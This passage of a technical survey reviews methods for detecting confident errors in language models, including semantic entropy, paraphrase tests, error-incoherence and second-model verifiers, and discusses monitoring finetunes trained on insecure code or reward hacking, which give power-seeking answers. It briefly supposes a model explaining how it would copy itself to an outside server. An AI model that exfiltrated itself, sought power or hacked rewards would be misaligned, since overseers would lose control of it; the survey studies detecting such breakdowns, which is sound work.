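Ten answers are a small sample. A model that gives 1942 a probability of 0.90 will produce ten identical answers only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and even a nine-to-one split gives an entropy of 0.33 nats. The result also depends on the temperature, a sampling setting that favours the most probable answers more strongly at lower values. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while 0.7 raises the 0.90 to about 0.97 and doubles the chance of ten identical answers to 70%. Farquhar and colleagues did not find their method particularly sensitive to the sampling details, but they were mostly measuring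 how well it ranks answers, and a fixed alarm threshold is more sensitive to them.

The grouping can also fail. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The method put the two dates in separate groups and treated a correct answer as uncertain.

"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" tested six instruction-tuned models, with up to 70 billion parameters, on five sets of questions. Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which counts different wordings as different answers. For longer texts, the paper split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. Claims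 were more likely to be false when the new answers varied more in meaning, and this measure detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may give the right protein variant one time and a wrong one the next. Their definition excludes errors that a model makes consistently because of misconceptions in its training data, false statements it makes in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. Many of these are confident errors. The experiments still counted them as wrong answers, so the AUROC of 0.790 probably understates how well semantic entropy detects confabulations.

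### Combining consistency with token probability

A model may repeat an answer while giving its tokens a low probability, so a monitor can look for two signs of doubt: answers that vary and tokens with low probability. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts wrong answers by both signs and predicts which kind of scorer (a method that rates how likely an answer is to be right) can detect each type.

| | Samples give different wrong answers | Samples give the same wrong answer |
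|---|---|---|
| High token confidence | Drift: comparing samples can detect it | Entrenched: neither signal can detect it |
| Low token confidence | Confabulation: both signals can detect it | Knotted: token probabilities can detect it |

Drift can occur even though two different answers cannot both have a probability above one half, because some scorers average over all the tokens in an answer. A model that hesitates over a name may be nearly certain of every word that follows, which raises the average. Only an independent judge, such as a second model, has a chance of detecting entrenched errors like the repeated 1942 in the earlier example.

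Chauhan tested this map on three models with four sets of 500 questions, taking five samples per question. Six scorers compared the samples, five used token probabilities, and four were judges. The table gives the best AUROC among the scorers that compare samples, then the best among those that use token probabilities.

| Questions | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.810 / 0.791 | 0.653 / 0.675 | 0.655 / 0.670 |
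| HaluEval (questions chosen to provoke errors) | 0.656 / 0.638 | 0.579 / 0.582 | 0.571 / 0.530 |
| PopQA (facts about famous and obscure subjects) | 0.666 / 0.695 | 0.774 / 0.802 | 0.787 / 0.686 |
| SelfAware (unanswerable questions) | 0.587 / 0.502 | 0.499 / 0.483 | 0.499 / 0.510 |

These figures are slightly inflated, because Chauhan picked the best scorer on the same questions used to calculate them. Neither signal is reliably better. On trivia, both work much worse for the two more accurate models, which fits the idea that a better model's remaining errors are more often entrenched.

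Chauhan checked the map against a measure independent of the scorers, the popularity of PopQA's subjects on Wikipedia. Errors caused by ignorance should vary from one repeat to the next, so questions about obscure subjects should mostly fall in the Confabulation cell. That was the largest cell for all three models, but it held only 38% to 50% of these questions. For GPT-4o and Gemini, about 30% were in the Entrenched cell. Chauhan suggests that a model asked for an obscure person's occupation sometimes settles on a common answer, such as "politician", and repeats it confidently, in which case repeating the question does not reveal that the model is guessing.

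The cells also depend on thresholds that Chauhan fitted separately for each model and question set, using the correct answers. An operator without those answers could not set the same thresholds.

### Unanswerable questions

The right response to an unanswerable question is to admit uncertainty. In the SelfAware test, a program searched the responses for phrases such as "I don't know" and counted any response without one as an invention. By that standard, the three models invented an answer 88% to 93% of the time. For GPT-4o, 13 of the 15 scorers had an AUROC below 0.5. The lowest was 0.331, for a scorer that uses the probability GPT-4o assigns to its own answer being true. The same scorer had an AUROC of 0.675 on trivia.

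An AUROC below 0.5 means that the scorers tended to rate admissions of uncertainty as more doubtful than inventions. This makes some sense, because a model that outputs "I don't know" is uncertain, but it leaves the scores useless for finding inventions.

Chauhan calls this a universal blind spot and argues that all such scorers must fail when a model confidently repeats an invention. The argument is sound for that case, but the experiment only partly shows that the case occurred. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the best scorer for comparing samples counted word-for-word matches and found practically none. Nearly every response got the same score, and the threshold put them all on the "consistent" side. The Entrenched figure of about 72% for these two models therefore does not show that they repeated themselves. The 62% for Llama-3-8B is better evidence, because its scorer compared meanings. The test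 also left out answerable questions, so it does not show whether a model is more uncertain about unanswerable questions than about answerable ones.

Chauhan then looked for a sign of the problem inside Llama-3-8B by training a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. A probe on the last layer learned to separate right from wrong answers on trivia with an AUROC of 0.72, but it scored only 0.44 on the unanswerable questions. Chauhan had compressed the model to save memory, but the uncompressed version did no better, at 0.43. A probe on layer 8 of 32 reached 0.63, the only result among the four layers tested that stayed distinguishable from chance after a correction for multiple tests. Llama-3-8B gave only 36 acceptable responses to these questions, so this is weak evidence that a model's activations contain information that its answers lack.

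*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) gives a more formal argument about such questions. Suppose someone asks what Dr. Yamamoto concluded in a 2021 study. If the study exists, an honest model should report its conclusion, and if it doesn't, the model should decline to answer. A model that receives only the question gives each response with the same probability in both cases. To be honest at least 60% of the time in each case, it would have to report the conclusion with a probability of at least 0.6 and decline with a probability of at least 0.6, which is impossible because the two can't add up to more than 1.

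Repeated sampling does not solve this, since it only estimates the same probabilities more accurately. But the argument assumes that the model stays the same whether or not the study exists. In practice, the model's training data would usually differ between the two cases, and its answers may well be more scattered when the study does not exist. Semantic entropy works to the extent that this difference in scatter occurs.

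In Mason and Anand's tests, four small models' ratings of their own confidence did worse than guessing, with AUROCs between 0.28 and 0.36. The models were most confident about plausible inventions. The entropy of their token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.757 on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. For citations, however, entropy was lower when the reference was invented, because the models wrote invented references in the standard format with little uncertainty and were less certain about the details of real ones.

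### The effect of post-training

A base language model has only learned to predict text. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, typically by training it on example responses and then on pairs of responses in which one is better. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Alignment Paradox* that post-training is a major cause of confident errors.

Five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters made far fewer confident errors than their post-trained versions on about 22,000 factual questions. An error counted as confident if its average token probability was at least 0.95. Each base model made between 38 and 104 such errors, and each post-trained model made between 560 and 2,061, an increase of between tenfold and 35-fold. Accuracy fell by only 8 to 11 percentage points, far too little to explain the increase.

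Huang and colleagues then asked the questions behind these confident errors ten more times, at a temperature of 0.7. In 68.4% of cases, the post-trained models kept giving the same false name. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on the base models but only 0.51, close to chance, on the post-trained ones.

This collapse is probably not a general effect of post-training, since the six models on which Farquhar and colleagues measured a mean of 0.790 were post-trained too. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports about 0.70 and 0.72 on two question sets with Qwen3-8B, which Huang and colleagues also tested. The lower temperature may explain part of the difference because it makes repeated answers agree more often. An operator would need to measure semantic entropy on the model, questions and settings in use.

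The cause of the increase is also less clear than Huang and colleagues suggest. Post-trained models normally receive questions inside a chat template, a fixed format that marks where the user's message begins and ends. Huang and colleagues gave the post-trained models the same plain prompts as the base models, without this template, to separate its effect from that of the changed weights.

| Model | Base model | Post-trained, with chat template | Post-trained, plain prompt |
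|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

The table gives the number of confident errors. Without the template, the post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many as the base models, so the changed weights matter. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the weights, but for LLaMA and Qwen, removing the template eliminated more than half of the confident errors.

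They trace the effect of the weights to the training objective. In direct preference optimization, a common method of training on pairs of responses, the loss for each pair is:

loss = −ln σ(βΔ)

Here Δ is how far training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, β is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so training always rewards a wider gap, even if the model has no knowledge to support either answer.

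Huang and colleagues propose a cap on βΔ that is lower when the original model is uncertain. After eight passes through the training data, Mistral-7B made 1,559 confident errors with the cap and 2,409 without it, a 35% reduction. After one pass, the reduction was only 2.4%. The cap therefore mainly prevents damage from prolonged training, and most of the confident errors remain.

### Confident errors despite available knowledge

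Some of these errors are about facts that the model can state correctly. Like the 2025 experiments by Simhi and colleagues, *HACK* finds them by changing the prompt for questions that a model answers reliably. A model met this standard on a question if its most probable answer and five answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5 were all correct. With a different but harmless prompt, three families of small models got between about 4% and 14% of these questions wrong. For example, Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful and accurate.

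Six right answers might be luck, so the researchers looked for independent evidence that the model knew the answers. They shifted its internal activations in a direction associated with right answers, which adds no new facts. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions the model had answered correctly before, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions it had got wrong all six times. The gap supports the distinction between errors the model makes despite knowing the answer and errors it makes because it doesn't know, although the method left most errors of both kinds uncorrected.

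When the models made errors despite knowing the answer, 9% to 43% of those errors were highly certain, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. With semantic entropy, one of the three measures, the share was 15% to 31% for the instruction-tuned models. The highly certain errors were also more likely than other errors to recur when the prompt changed. The sets of certain errors from the two prompts overlapped by 13% to 27%, compared with 4% to 10% for random sets of errors of the same size.

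The results on post-training are mixed. When the researchers measured certainty with semantic entropy, instruction tuning raised Mistral's share of high-certainty errors from 11% to 23% on one question set and from 20% to 31% on the other. When they used the probability of the first token instead, the share rose on one set and fell on the other.

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, examined the probabilities that models gave to the first token of an answer. Across nine instruction-tuned models, in between 16% and 47% of wrong answers, the model had given a total probability of at least 0.2 to tokens that could begin the right answer, and the share was higher in larger models. This overstates how often the models had the right answer available, because in about 80% of these cases the model chose a suitable first token and then went wrong. A suitable first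 token can also begin a wrong answer, as "Adam" can begin both Adam Smith and Adam Levine. The remaining cases, in which the model chose an unsuitable first token, make up only 3% to 10% of all errors.

Those cases are still useful for understanding confident errors. The average probability of the wrong first token was about 0.3 in base models of every size. In instruction-tuned Qwen models, the average rose from 0.31 in the smallest to 0.57 in the largest, so the larger ones made this kind of mistake with more confidence.

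### Voting on the answer

In self-consistency, the operator samples several answers and keeps the most common one. This can correct some errors that come from always taking the most probable token. In an example from Yeom and colleagues, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gives "Saint" a probability of 0.24, "St" 0.12 and "C" 0.13, and all three can begin an accepted name for the building. The most probable single token is "Mos", at 0.31, which begins a wrong answer. If the model completes each name as expected, sampling answers and grouping them by meaning would give the cathedral about half of the votes, enough to win.

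Majority voting increases the error rate when the wrong answer has most of the probability. If a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, a majority vote among eleven samples is wrong about 75% of the time. In Huang and colleagues' study, a vote among ten samples from LLaMA-3-8B removed only 6.8% of the confident errors. Telling the model to express doubt removed 5.6%, but the model then kept only 65% of its right answers.

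### Looking behind unanimous answers

When all the sampled answers to a question have the same meaning, semantic entropy is 0, so it can't be used to rank such questions against each other. Ma and colleagues propose Semantic Energy, a measure meant to distinguish them using the model's logits, the raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 10 and 5 for two tokens give the same probabilities as logits of 3 and −2. They suggest that the overall level of the logits, which is lost in this conversion, reflects how familiar the model is with the question.

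For a group of answers with the same meaning, the measure is:

uncertainty = −(1/n) Σ (average logit of the tokens in each answer)

The sum covers the answers in the group, and n is the total number of samples. High logits give low uncertainty. If the logits are positive, a larger group also has lower uncertainty, so the measure still reflects agreement.

The table gives the results for two models on Chinese (CSQA) and English (TriviaQA) questions. The last two columns cover only the questions where all the samples agreed.

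| Model and questions | AUROC of semantic entropy | AUROC of Semantic Energy | Wrong answers when all samples agreed | AUROC of Semantic Energy when all samples agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, CSQA | 0.716 | 0.761 | 44% | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 25% | 0.621 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, CSQA | 0.774 | 0.802 | 23% | 0.589 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 14% | 0.658 |

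Unanimous answers were often wrong, and semantic entropy can't separate the wrong ones from the right ones (its AUROC on them is exactly 0.5). Semantic Energy does better, but with an AUROC of about 0.6, many confident errors would still get lower uncertainty scores than correct answers.

The measure has a theoretical weakness similar to that of vacuity in evidential networks. Adding the same number to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the training loss, so training does not directly determine the level of the logits. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that logits are not true measures of energy and behave like energy only because of side effects of initialisation and regularisation.

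### Changing the wording

Another way to get past unanimous answers is to change the question. Kim and colleagues propose a test that starts from a wrong answer and asks again with different phrasings, instructions and sampling settings, none of which gives the model any new information. The result places the error in one of three groups:

- If any version of the question produces the right answer, the error is a "semantic illusion".
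- If none does, but the model expresses doubt at least once, the case counts as expressed uncertainty.
- If every version produces a wrong answer without any doubt, the error is a "confabulation".

The term "confabulation" can be confusing, because Farquhar and colleagues use it for errors that change easily and Kim and colleagues use it for errors that persist. A model that gives the right target for sotorasib only some of the time is confabulating in Farquhar and colleagues' sense, but Kim and colleagues would call its error a semantic illusion. If a model repeats the same misconception every time, only Kim and colleagues would call it confabulation. A model that gives a different wrong answer to every version of the question fits both definitions. "Persistent error" and "wording-sensitive error" are clearer names for what Kim and colleagues call confabulation and semantic illusion.

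The test covered Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with up to 30 paraphrases per question, though about ten were enough for reasonably stable labels. Of the initially wrong answers, 62% were wording-sensitive, 36% were persistent and 2% were expressed uncertainty. Adding an instruction that allowed the model to say "I don't know" reduced persistent errors to 4% and raised expressed uncertainty to 32%. For many errors that looked persistent, then, the model would express uncertainty if the prompt allowed it.

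The distinction helps predict which errors are easy to correct. Seven existing uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the wording-sensitive errors that they detected, but only 4% of the persistent ones. When the prompt allowed the models to admit ignorance, the same methods missed half of the remaining persistent errors. Methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20% of the persistent errors.

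A single right answer, however, is weak evidence of knowledge. A model that guesses correctly one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one right answer in ten attempts and a 96% chance in 30. The typical wording-sensitive question in these tests had a right answer for only 13% to 17% of its paraphrases, so a vote among the paraphrases would often have chosen a wrong answer. More attempts can shrink the group of persistent errors but not enlarge it, so Kim and colleagues treat its size as an upper limit on how much the model cannot recall.

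The test also requires knowing the right answer, so a monitor cannot run it on a new question. The monitor can still check whether the model's answer changes with the wording, but a misconception that the model repeats for every paraphrase will look the same as a well-known fact.

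## Do contradictory answers show that a model is broken?

A model that gives four different dates for the same event probably hasn't learned the date. If it first generates a promise never to copy itself to an outside server and then, given the same prompt again, generates an explanation of how it would do so, we might suspect a malfunction instead. But answers can also vary for harmless reasons, and some measures of "incoherence" respond to things other than contradiction.

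### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems that fail tend to fail the same way each time. A consistent failure may mean that a system is pursuing the wrong goal, while an inconsistent one is more like an industrial accident. To measure this, they split a model's error on each question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

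Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how far individual attempts scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variation between attempts:

error-incoherence = variance / error

It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its average answer is right and only the scatter causes errors.

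Programming tasks give the simplest example. A unit test is an automatic check that a piece of code either passes (1) or fails (0). Suppose a model's code passes a test in 24 of 30 attempts, so its average result is 0.8. The error, the average squared distance from 1, is 0.2. The squared bias is (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, which leaves a variance of 0.16. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, 0.16/0.2, or 0.8.

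For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version of this split based on the logarithms of probabilities. They calculated the "average answer" as a geometric mean by averaging each option's log-probability over all the attempts, converting the results back to probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1.

The tested models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all of which can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), a general-knowledge test (MMLU), software repairs (SWE-Bench) and questions about the models' own attitudes to AI safety. Each question got at least 30 attempts. On GPQA and MMLU, the attempts used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three samples for each set, so part of the variance on those tests comes from changes in the prompt.

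On every task, the models' errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with reasoning longer than the median had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although their accuracy was similar. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in most cases. Averaging several attempts reduced it much more, because averaging divides the variance by the number of attempts but leaves the bias unchanged.

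Larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 but not for Llama 3. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate an algorithm that searches for the lowest point of a curved surface. The larger models reduced their bias faster than their variance, so their remaining errors were more incoherent.

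### Why the ratio rises with accuracy

In the unit-test example, error-incoherence rises as the model improves. If the pass rate is p, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so error-incoherence is p. When a model goes from passing a test half the time to passing it 90% of the time, its error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9, even though its variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09.

In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) raise the same kind of objection for multiple-choice questions. They invented sets of nine answers to a three-option question and scored them with Hägele and colleagues' code.

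| How the nine answers divide | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Eight right, one wrong | 1.000 |
| One right, eight giving the same wrong answer | 0.125 |
| Four right, three giving one wrong answer and two giving the other | 0.997 |
| Three for each option | 0.940 |

The models in the top two rows are equally consistent, since each gives the same answer eight times out of nine. Yet the one that is usually right gets the highest possible incoherence score, even higher than the model in the bottom row, which answers as if at random.

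This happens because the geometric mean puts nearly all the probability on the most common answer. Let g be the share of attempts that give the right answer and m the share that give the most common one. When one answer is clearly the most common:

error-incoherence ≈ (1 − m) / (1 − g)

If the most common answer is right, m equals g and the ratio is 1, regardless of how often the model errs. If the model gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine and the right answer once, the ratio is (1/9)/(8/9), or 0.125.

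Over a whole test, error-incoherence is roughly the number of attempts that differ from the model's usual answer divided by the number that are wrong. Suppose a weak model attempts 100 questions ten times each. It always gives the same wrong answer to 50 of them and gets the other 50 right eight times out of ten. It differs from its usual answer 100 times and is wrong 600 times, a ratio of 0.17. A stronger model always gives the same wrong answer to only 10 questions, gets 40 right eight times out of ten and always gets the other 50 right. It differs from its usual answer 80 times and is wrong 180 times, a ratio of 0.44. The stronger model therefore has a much higher error-incoherence, even though it changes its answer less often.

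Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families:

- the entropy of the answers
- how often two attempts at the same question disagree
- how often an attempt differs from the model's most common answer
- how often the model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right

On the hardest fifth of MMLU, error-incoherence was higher for the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models than for the smallest. All four alternative measures were lower for the largest model in every family, and the same was true on GPQA. This is strong evidence that the higher error-incoherence does not mean larger models contradict themselves more.

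The objection is weaker against the finding about reasoning length. Accuracy fell on questions that needed longer reasoning, which by itself would tend to lower the ratio, but the ratio rose. Accuracy also can't explain the difference between long and short attempts at the same question, because it was about equal in both groups. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* offers a different explanation. A short argument may support only one or two of the options, while a long one can support more of them, so the pattern could come from the questions rather than the models. Either way, anyone monitoring a healthy model should expect its wrong answers to vary more on long tasks.

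Hägele and colleagues do not appear to have replied to Graham and colleagues, but they did respond to an earlier critic, RobertM, who wrote *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. RobertM points out that a model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would count as highly incoherent, while a broken model that gives the same output for every input would count as extremely coherent. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of *The Hot Mess of AI*, agrees about the broken model and replies that the ratio describes the make-up of a model's errors, not how often it makes them. Another co-author suggests "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The paper's conference abstract used "incoherence", which a later version replaced with "error-incoherence".

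Error-incoherence is therefore a poor way to detect breakdowns. The system that answers every question with exclamation marks would score 0, and a healthy model's score can rise because the model has improved. Calculating the ratio also requires the right answers, which a monitor usually lacks and three of the four alternatives don't need.

### Harmless reasons for different answers

Measuring disagreement directly avoids these problems, but we still have to interpret the disagreement. Graham and colleagues identify two causes that earlier researchers had not taken seriously enough. One is ambiguity, where a question has several reasonable readings. The other is indifference, where several answers are equally acceptable. For example, a model asked to name a desert animal can answer "camel" one time and "scorpion" the next without contradicting itself.

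*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested how such questions affect uncertainty scores. Each of its 539 questions comes in three versions. One has a single right answer, and another accepts any of several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third omits a key detail, so the model should ask for clarification. Across five models, all sixteen uncertainty measures were worse at picking out bad answers when several answers were acceptable or when the test included ambiguous questions. The measures were scored by prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. For semantic entropy, the ratio fell from 0.589 on single-answer questions to 0.429 on those with several acceptable answers, and to 0.444 on a mixture of single-answer and ambiguous questions.

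Uncertainty scores rose, as expected, when questions had several acceptable answers, but fell when questions were ambiguous. This is probably because the models often settled on one reading and answered confidently. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) explains that a model will not show a question's ambiguity in its output if it can produce only one of the valid answers. Whether an ambiguous question leads to contradictory answers therefore depends on the model as well as the question.

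The content of contradictory answers can help to identify why they disagree. Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, sampled ten answers per question and had a second model examine the disagreements. When they asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, some answers named Robert Borden, who served until July, and others named Arthur Meighen, who took over then. Both are right, under different readings of "in 1920". A gap in knowledge explains the disagreement in another example, where half of a model's answers about the energy changes in a torch wrongly treated the battery as a store of electrical energy instead of chemical energy.

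Nan and colleagues checked the second model's diagnoses by clarifying the questions and sampling answers again. Clarification sharply reduced disagreement where the diagnosis was ambiguity, but had little effect where it was missing knowledge. They tested old models, Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, but the check does not depend on the model. It also does not require knowing the right answer, although someone has to know what the question was supposed to mean.

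Numerical answers also vary from run to run, so two inconsistent estimates may only reflect noise. *Same Place, Different Answer* (2026) compared models' estimates for census tracts with the sums of their estimates for the smaller areas inside them. To find out how much of the mismatch could be due to noise, the researchers adjusted the averaged answers so that they added up exactly, put the models' own run-to-run noise back in, and repeated this 1,000 times. None of the simulations produced a mismatch as large as the real one.

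*Latent Coherence* (2026) uses rewording for a similar purpose. The probability of rain should equal the probability of rain given a storm warning times the probability of a warning, plus the probability of rain given no warning times the probability of no warning. If a model's estimates break this rule, the researchers reword the questions and ask again. If the gap between the two sides of the equation scatters around zero, it is noise from the wording, but if it stays the same in every wording, the model's judgements are inconsistent.

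Varying its answers can be the best thing for a model to do. A commenter on RobertM's post notes that playing some games well requires choosing moves at random, and that creative writing suffers if a model always produces the same thing.

### Questions that should have one answer

Graham and colleagues wrote 175 questions for which neither ambiguity nor indifference should excuse a contradiction. The questions cover clear-cut moral cases, high-stakes advice, AI safety, the model's current situation, its knowledge of itself, and claims from users who are deluded or want flattery. Examples include whether it is fine to drive home after four beers in two hours and what tools the model has access to.

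The questions are open-ended, so a model can consistently point out that a question is unclear. Forcing a model to choose between fixed options may create disagreement among its answers. In an example from Hägele and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between options A and B on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected. They chose this example because it was one of the most variable in the dataset.

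Each model answered every question 20 times at a temperature of 1. A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then grouped compatible answers, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the groups. Semantic entropy is similar, but it requires the answers in a group to be equivalent, not just compatible.

The 16 frontier models had an average entropy of 0.06 nats. A question with one stray answer among 20 has an entropy of 0.20 nats, so the average would be about 0.06 if three questions in ten had a single stray answer and the rest had none. Graham and colleagues also tested 13 finetunes, which are versions of GPT-4.1 trained further on a narrow set of examples. The one trained to write insecure code averaged 0.89 nats, which is the entropy of 20 answers split 13, 4 and 3 among three incompatible positions.

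Many of the contradictions were obvious. When Graham and colleagues asked about unintended goals, one of the insecure-code model's answers was that it always sought power, and another was that it wanted to make the world a better place. A model trained on toilet humour answered in one case that it had the persona of Taylor Swift.

The scores depend on the judge, which performed well when checked. When the researchers reran it with the answers shuffled, it reached the same verdict 92% of the time on whether a set contained more than one position. It made no mistakes on 87 artificial sets with known groupings, including some with one contrary answer among 20. A smaller judge agreed with it 92% of the time. The choice of questions is a weaker point. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that their view of where a model ought to be consistent largely matches what developers train frontier models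 to do, which may favour those models.

In a further test, they asked 20 mostly factual questions with three different framings, such as a neutral version, one in which the user hopes for "yes" and one in which the user hopes for "no". They split the total entropy of the answers into two parts:

total entropy = average entropy within a framing + extra entropy from pooling the framings

The extra entropy reflects how much the framing changes the answers. A model that always tells users what they want to hear would have high extra entropy but no entropy within a framing. In the finetunes that varied noticeably, most of the entropy occurred within a framing, so they contradicted themselves even when the prompt stayed the same.

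### Contradiction and loss of ability

If contradictory answers came from general damage to a model, models that contradict themselves should also do worse at other tasks. Graham and colleagues tested the finetunes on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems on which the original GPT-4.1 scores 0.94. Some finetunes have a second version, trained on examples that include more explanation and, where appropriate, reasoning.

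| Training data | GSM8K score | Score of the version with more explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Wolf (biographical material) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Left-wing economics | 0.94 | not tested |
| Right-wing economics | 0.95 | not tested |
| Toilet humour | 0.93 | not tested |

A one-point difference could be due to chance. The insecure-code and reward-hacking models clearly got worse and were among the most contradictory, so for them the experiment cannot separate incoherence from loss of ability. But the Wolf model also contradicted itself, and it did as well at mathematics as the original. The two economics models also kept their scores, although their answers in the framing test varied more than those of any frontier model.

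The lower scores may not mean that the models lost mathematical knowledge. A version of the insecure-code model trained on data with more explanation scored 0.93, so the original may just have learned to answer without working through the problem. GSM8K is also an easy test for models of this kind, and a harder one might have revealed damage that GSM8K did not.

Two changes to the economics training made the answers about as stable as those of the frontier models: rewriting the examples in the tone of an ordinary assistant, and mixing in an equal number of harmless examples. The mathematics scores stayed at 0.94 or 0.95 after either change. Comparing repeated answers therefore distinguished the unstable economics models from the stable ones, while a mathematics test would not have.

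Graham and colleagues conclude that many of the finetunes researchers use to study misaligned AI are broken. This seems fair for the insecure-code model, which behaves abnormally on many kinds of question and has become worse at mathematics. The Wolf model is harder to classify because its training changed how consistently it answers some questions but left at least one major ability intact. Calling it broken requires deciding which behaviour counts as normal. In practice, the remedy for both models is to restore the original weights.

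Loss of ability can also occur without contradiction, as in the model that answers everything with exclamation marks.

Reading answers one at a time may also miss the problem. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports finetunes that are 99% coherent, up from 67% for earlier ones, but this figure comes from rating each response separately. A model could pass such a test even if it sensibly defended a position in one response and the opposite position in another.

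### Using contradictions in a monitor

Contradictory answers can reveal changes that an ability test misses. They are also evidence against a stable confident error, because a model that is confident that the answer is 1942 will rarely answer 1941. The remaining explanations are ignorance, breakdown and the harmless causes, so an operator would need to rule out several others before treating contradiction as a warning of breakdown.

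| Other cause | How to check for it |
|---|---|
| The answers use different words for the same position | Group the answers by compatibility, and repeat the grouping with the answers in a new order |
| Several answers are acceptable | Use questions where only one position is defensible |
| The question is ambiguous | Clarify it and ask again; disagreement should fall |
| The prompts differ | Compare answers to exactly the same prompt |
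| The model lacks a fact | Supply the fact and ask again |
| The task needs long reasoning, or the temperature is high | Compare with a healthy copy on the same task and settings |

A single contradiction on a user's question is weak evidence that a model is broken, because most of these causes are common and hard to rule out for one question. An operator can get better evidence by recording how often the healthy model contradicts itself on a fixed set of test questions, then repeating the test regularly and looking for an increase across unrelated topics.

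The framing test suggests that severe cases would be easy to detect. Every frontier model kept to one position on at least 17 of the 20 questions, while the insecure-code and reward-hacking models did so on none. An alarm triggered by split answers on four or more questions would have flagged both of these models and none of the 16 frontier models. But this threshold was chosen using the same data, and milder damage would be harder to separate from normal variation.

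Rare contradictions are easy to miss. If a model takes an incompatible position in 1% of its answers to a question, 20 samples have only about an 18% chance of including one. Full coverage also takes a fair amount of work, since sampling 175 questions 20 times each means generating and judging 3,500 answers for every check.

A clear increase would still not identify the cause. The weights may have changed, someone may have edited the instructions that accompany every question, or the serving software may have developed a fault. Running the same questions on a trusted copy of the weights, with the current instructions and software, would help narrow this down. If the contradictions disappear, the weights are the likely cause, and if they persist, the operator should look at the instructions and software first.

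## Can a second model expose a confident error?

In Chauhan's map, only an independent judge might catch an entrenched error, such as an answer of 1942 that never varies. A second model may well have learned 1941 and would then disagree with the first. A second model helps less the more often both models have learned the same wrong answer.

### Scoring one model's answer with another

A monitor can compare two models by having both answer a question and checking whether the answers match. Gorbett and Jana propose a method that takes less compute. One model, the generator, answers the question with randomness switched off. A second model, the verifier, reads the question and the answer but writes nothing. At each position in the answer, the verifier computes a probability for every possible token, just as it would when writing, and the monitor looks up the probability of the token that the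 generator chose.

Cross-model perplexity (CMP) combines these probabilities:

CMP = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ ln pₜ )

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, and pₜ is the probability the verifier assigns to token t given the question and the earlier tokens. CMP is 1 if every pₜ is 1, and it rises as the probabilities fall.

Cross-model entropy (CME) is the average entropy of the verifier's whole distribution at the same positions:

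CME = (1/T) Σₜ Hₜ

Suppose the verifier splits each year into two tokens. It gives "19" a probability of 0.98 and "20" 0.02. After "19", it gives "41" a probability of 0.94, "42" 0.04 and "39" 0.02.

| Generator's answer | Verifier's probabilities for its tokens | CMP | CME (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 0.98, 0.94 | 1.04 | 0.18 |
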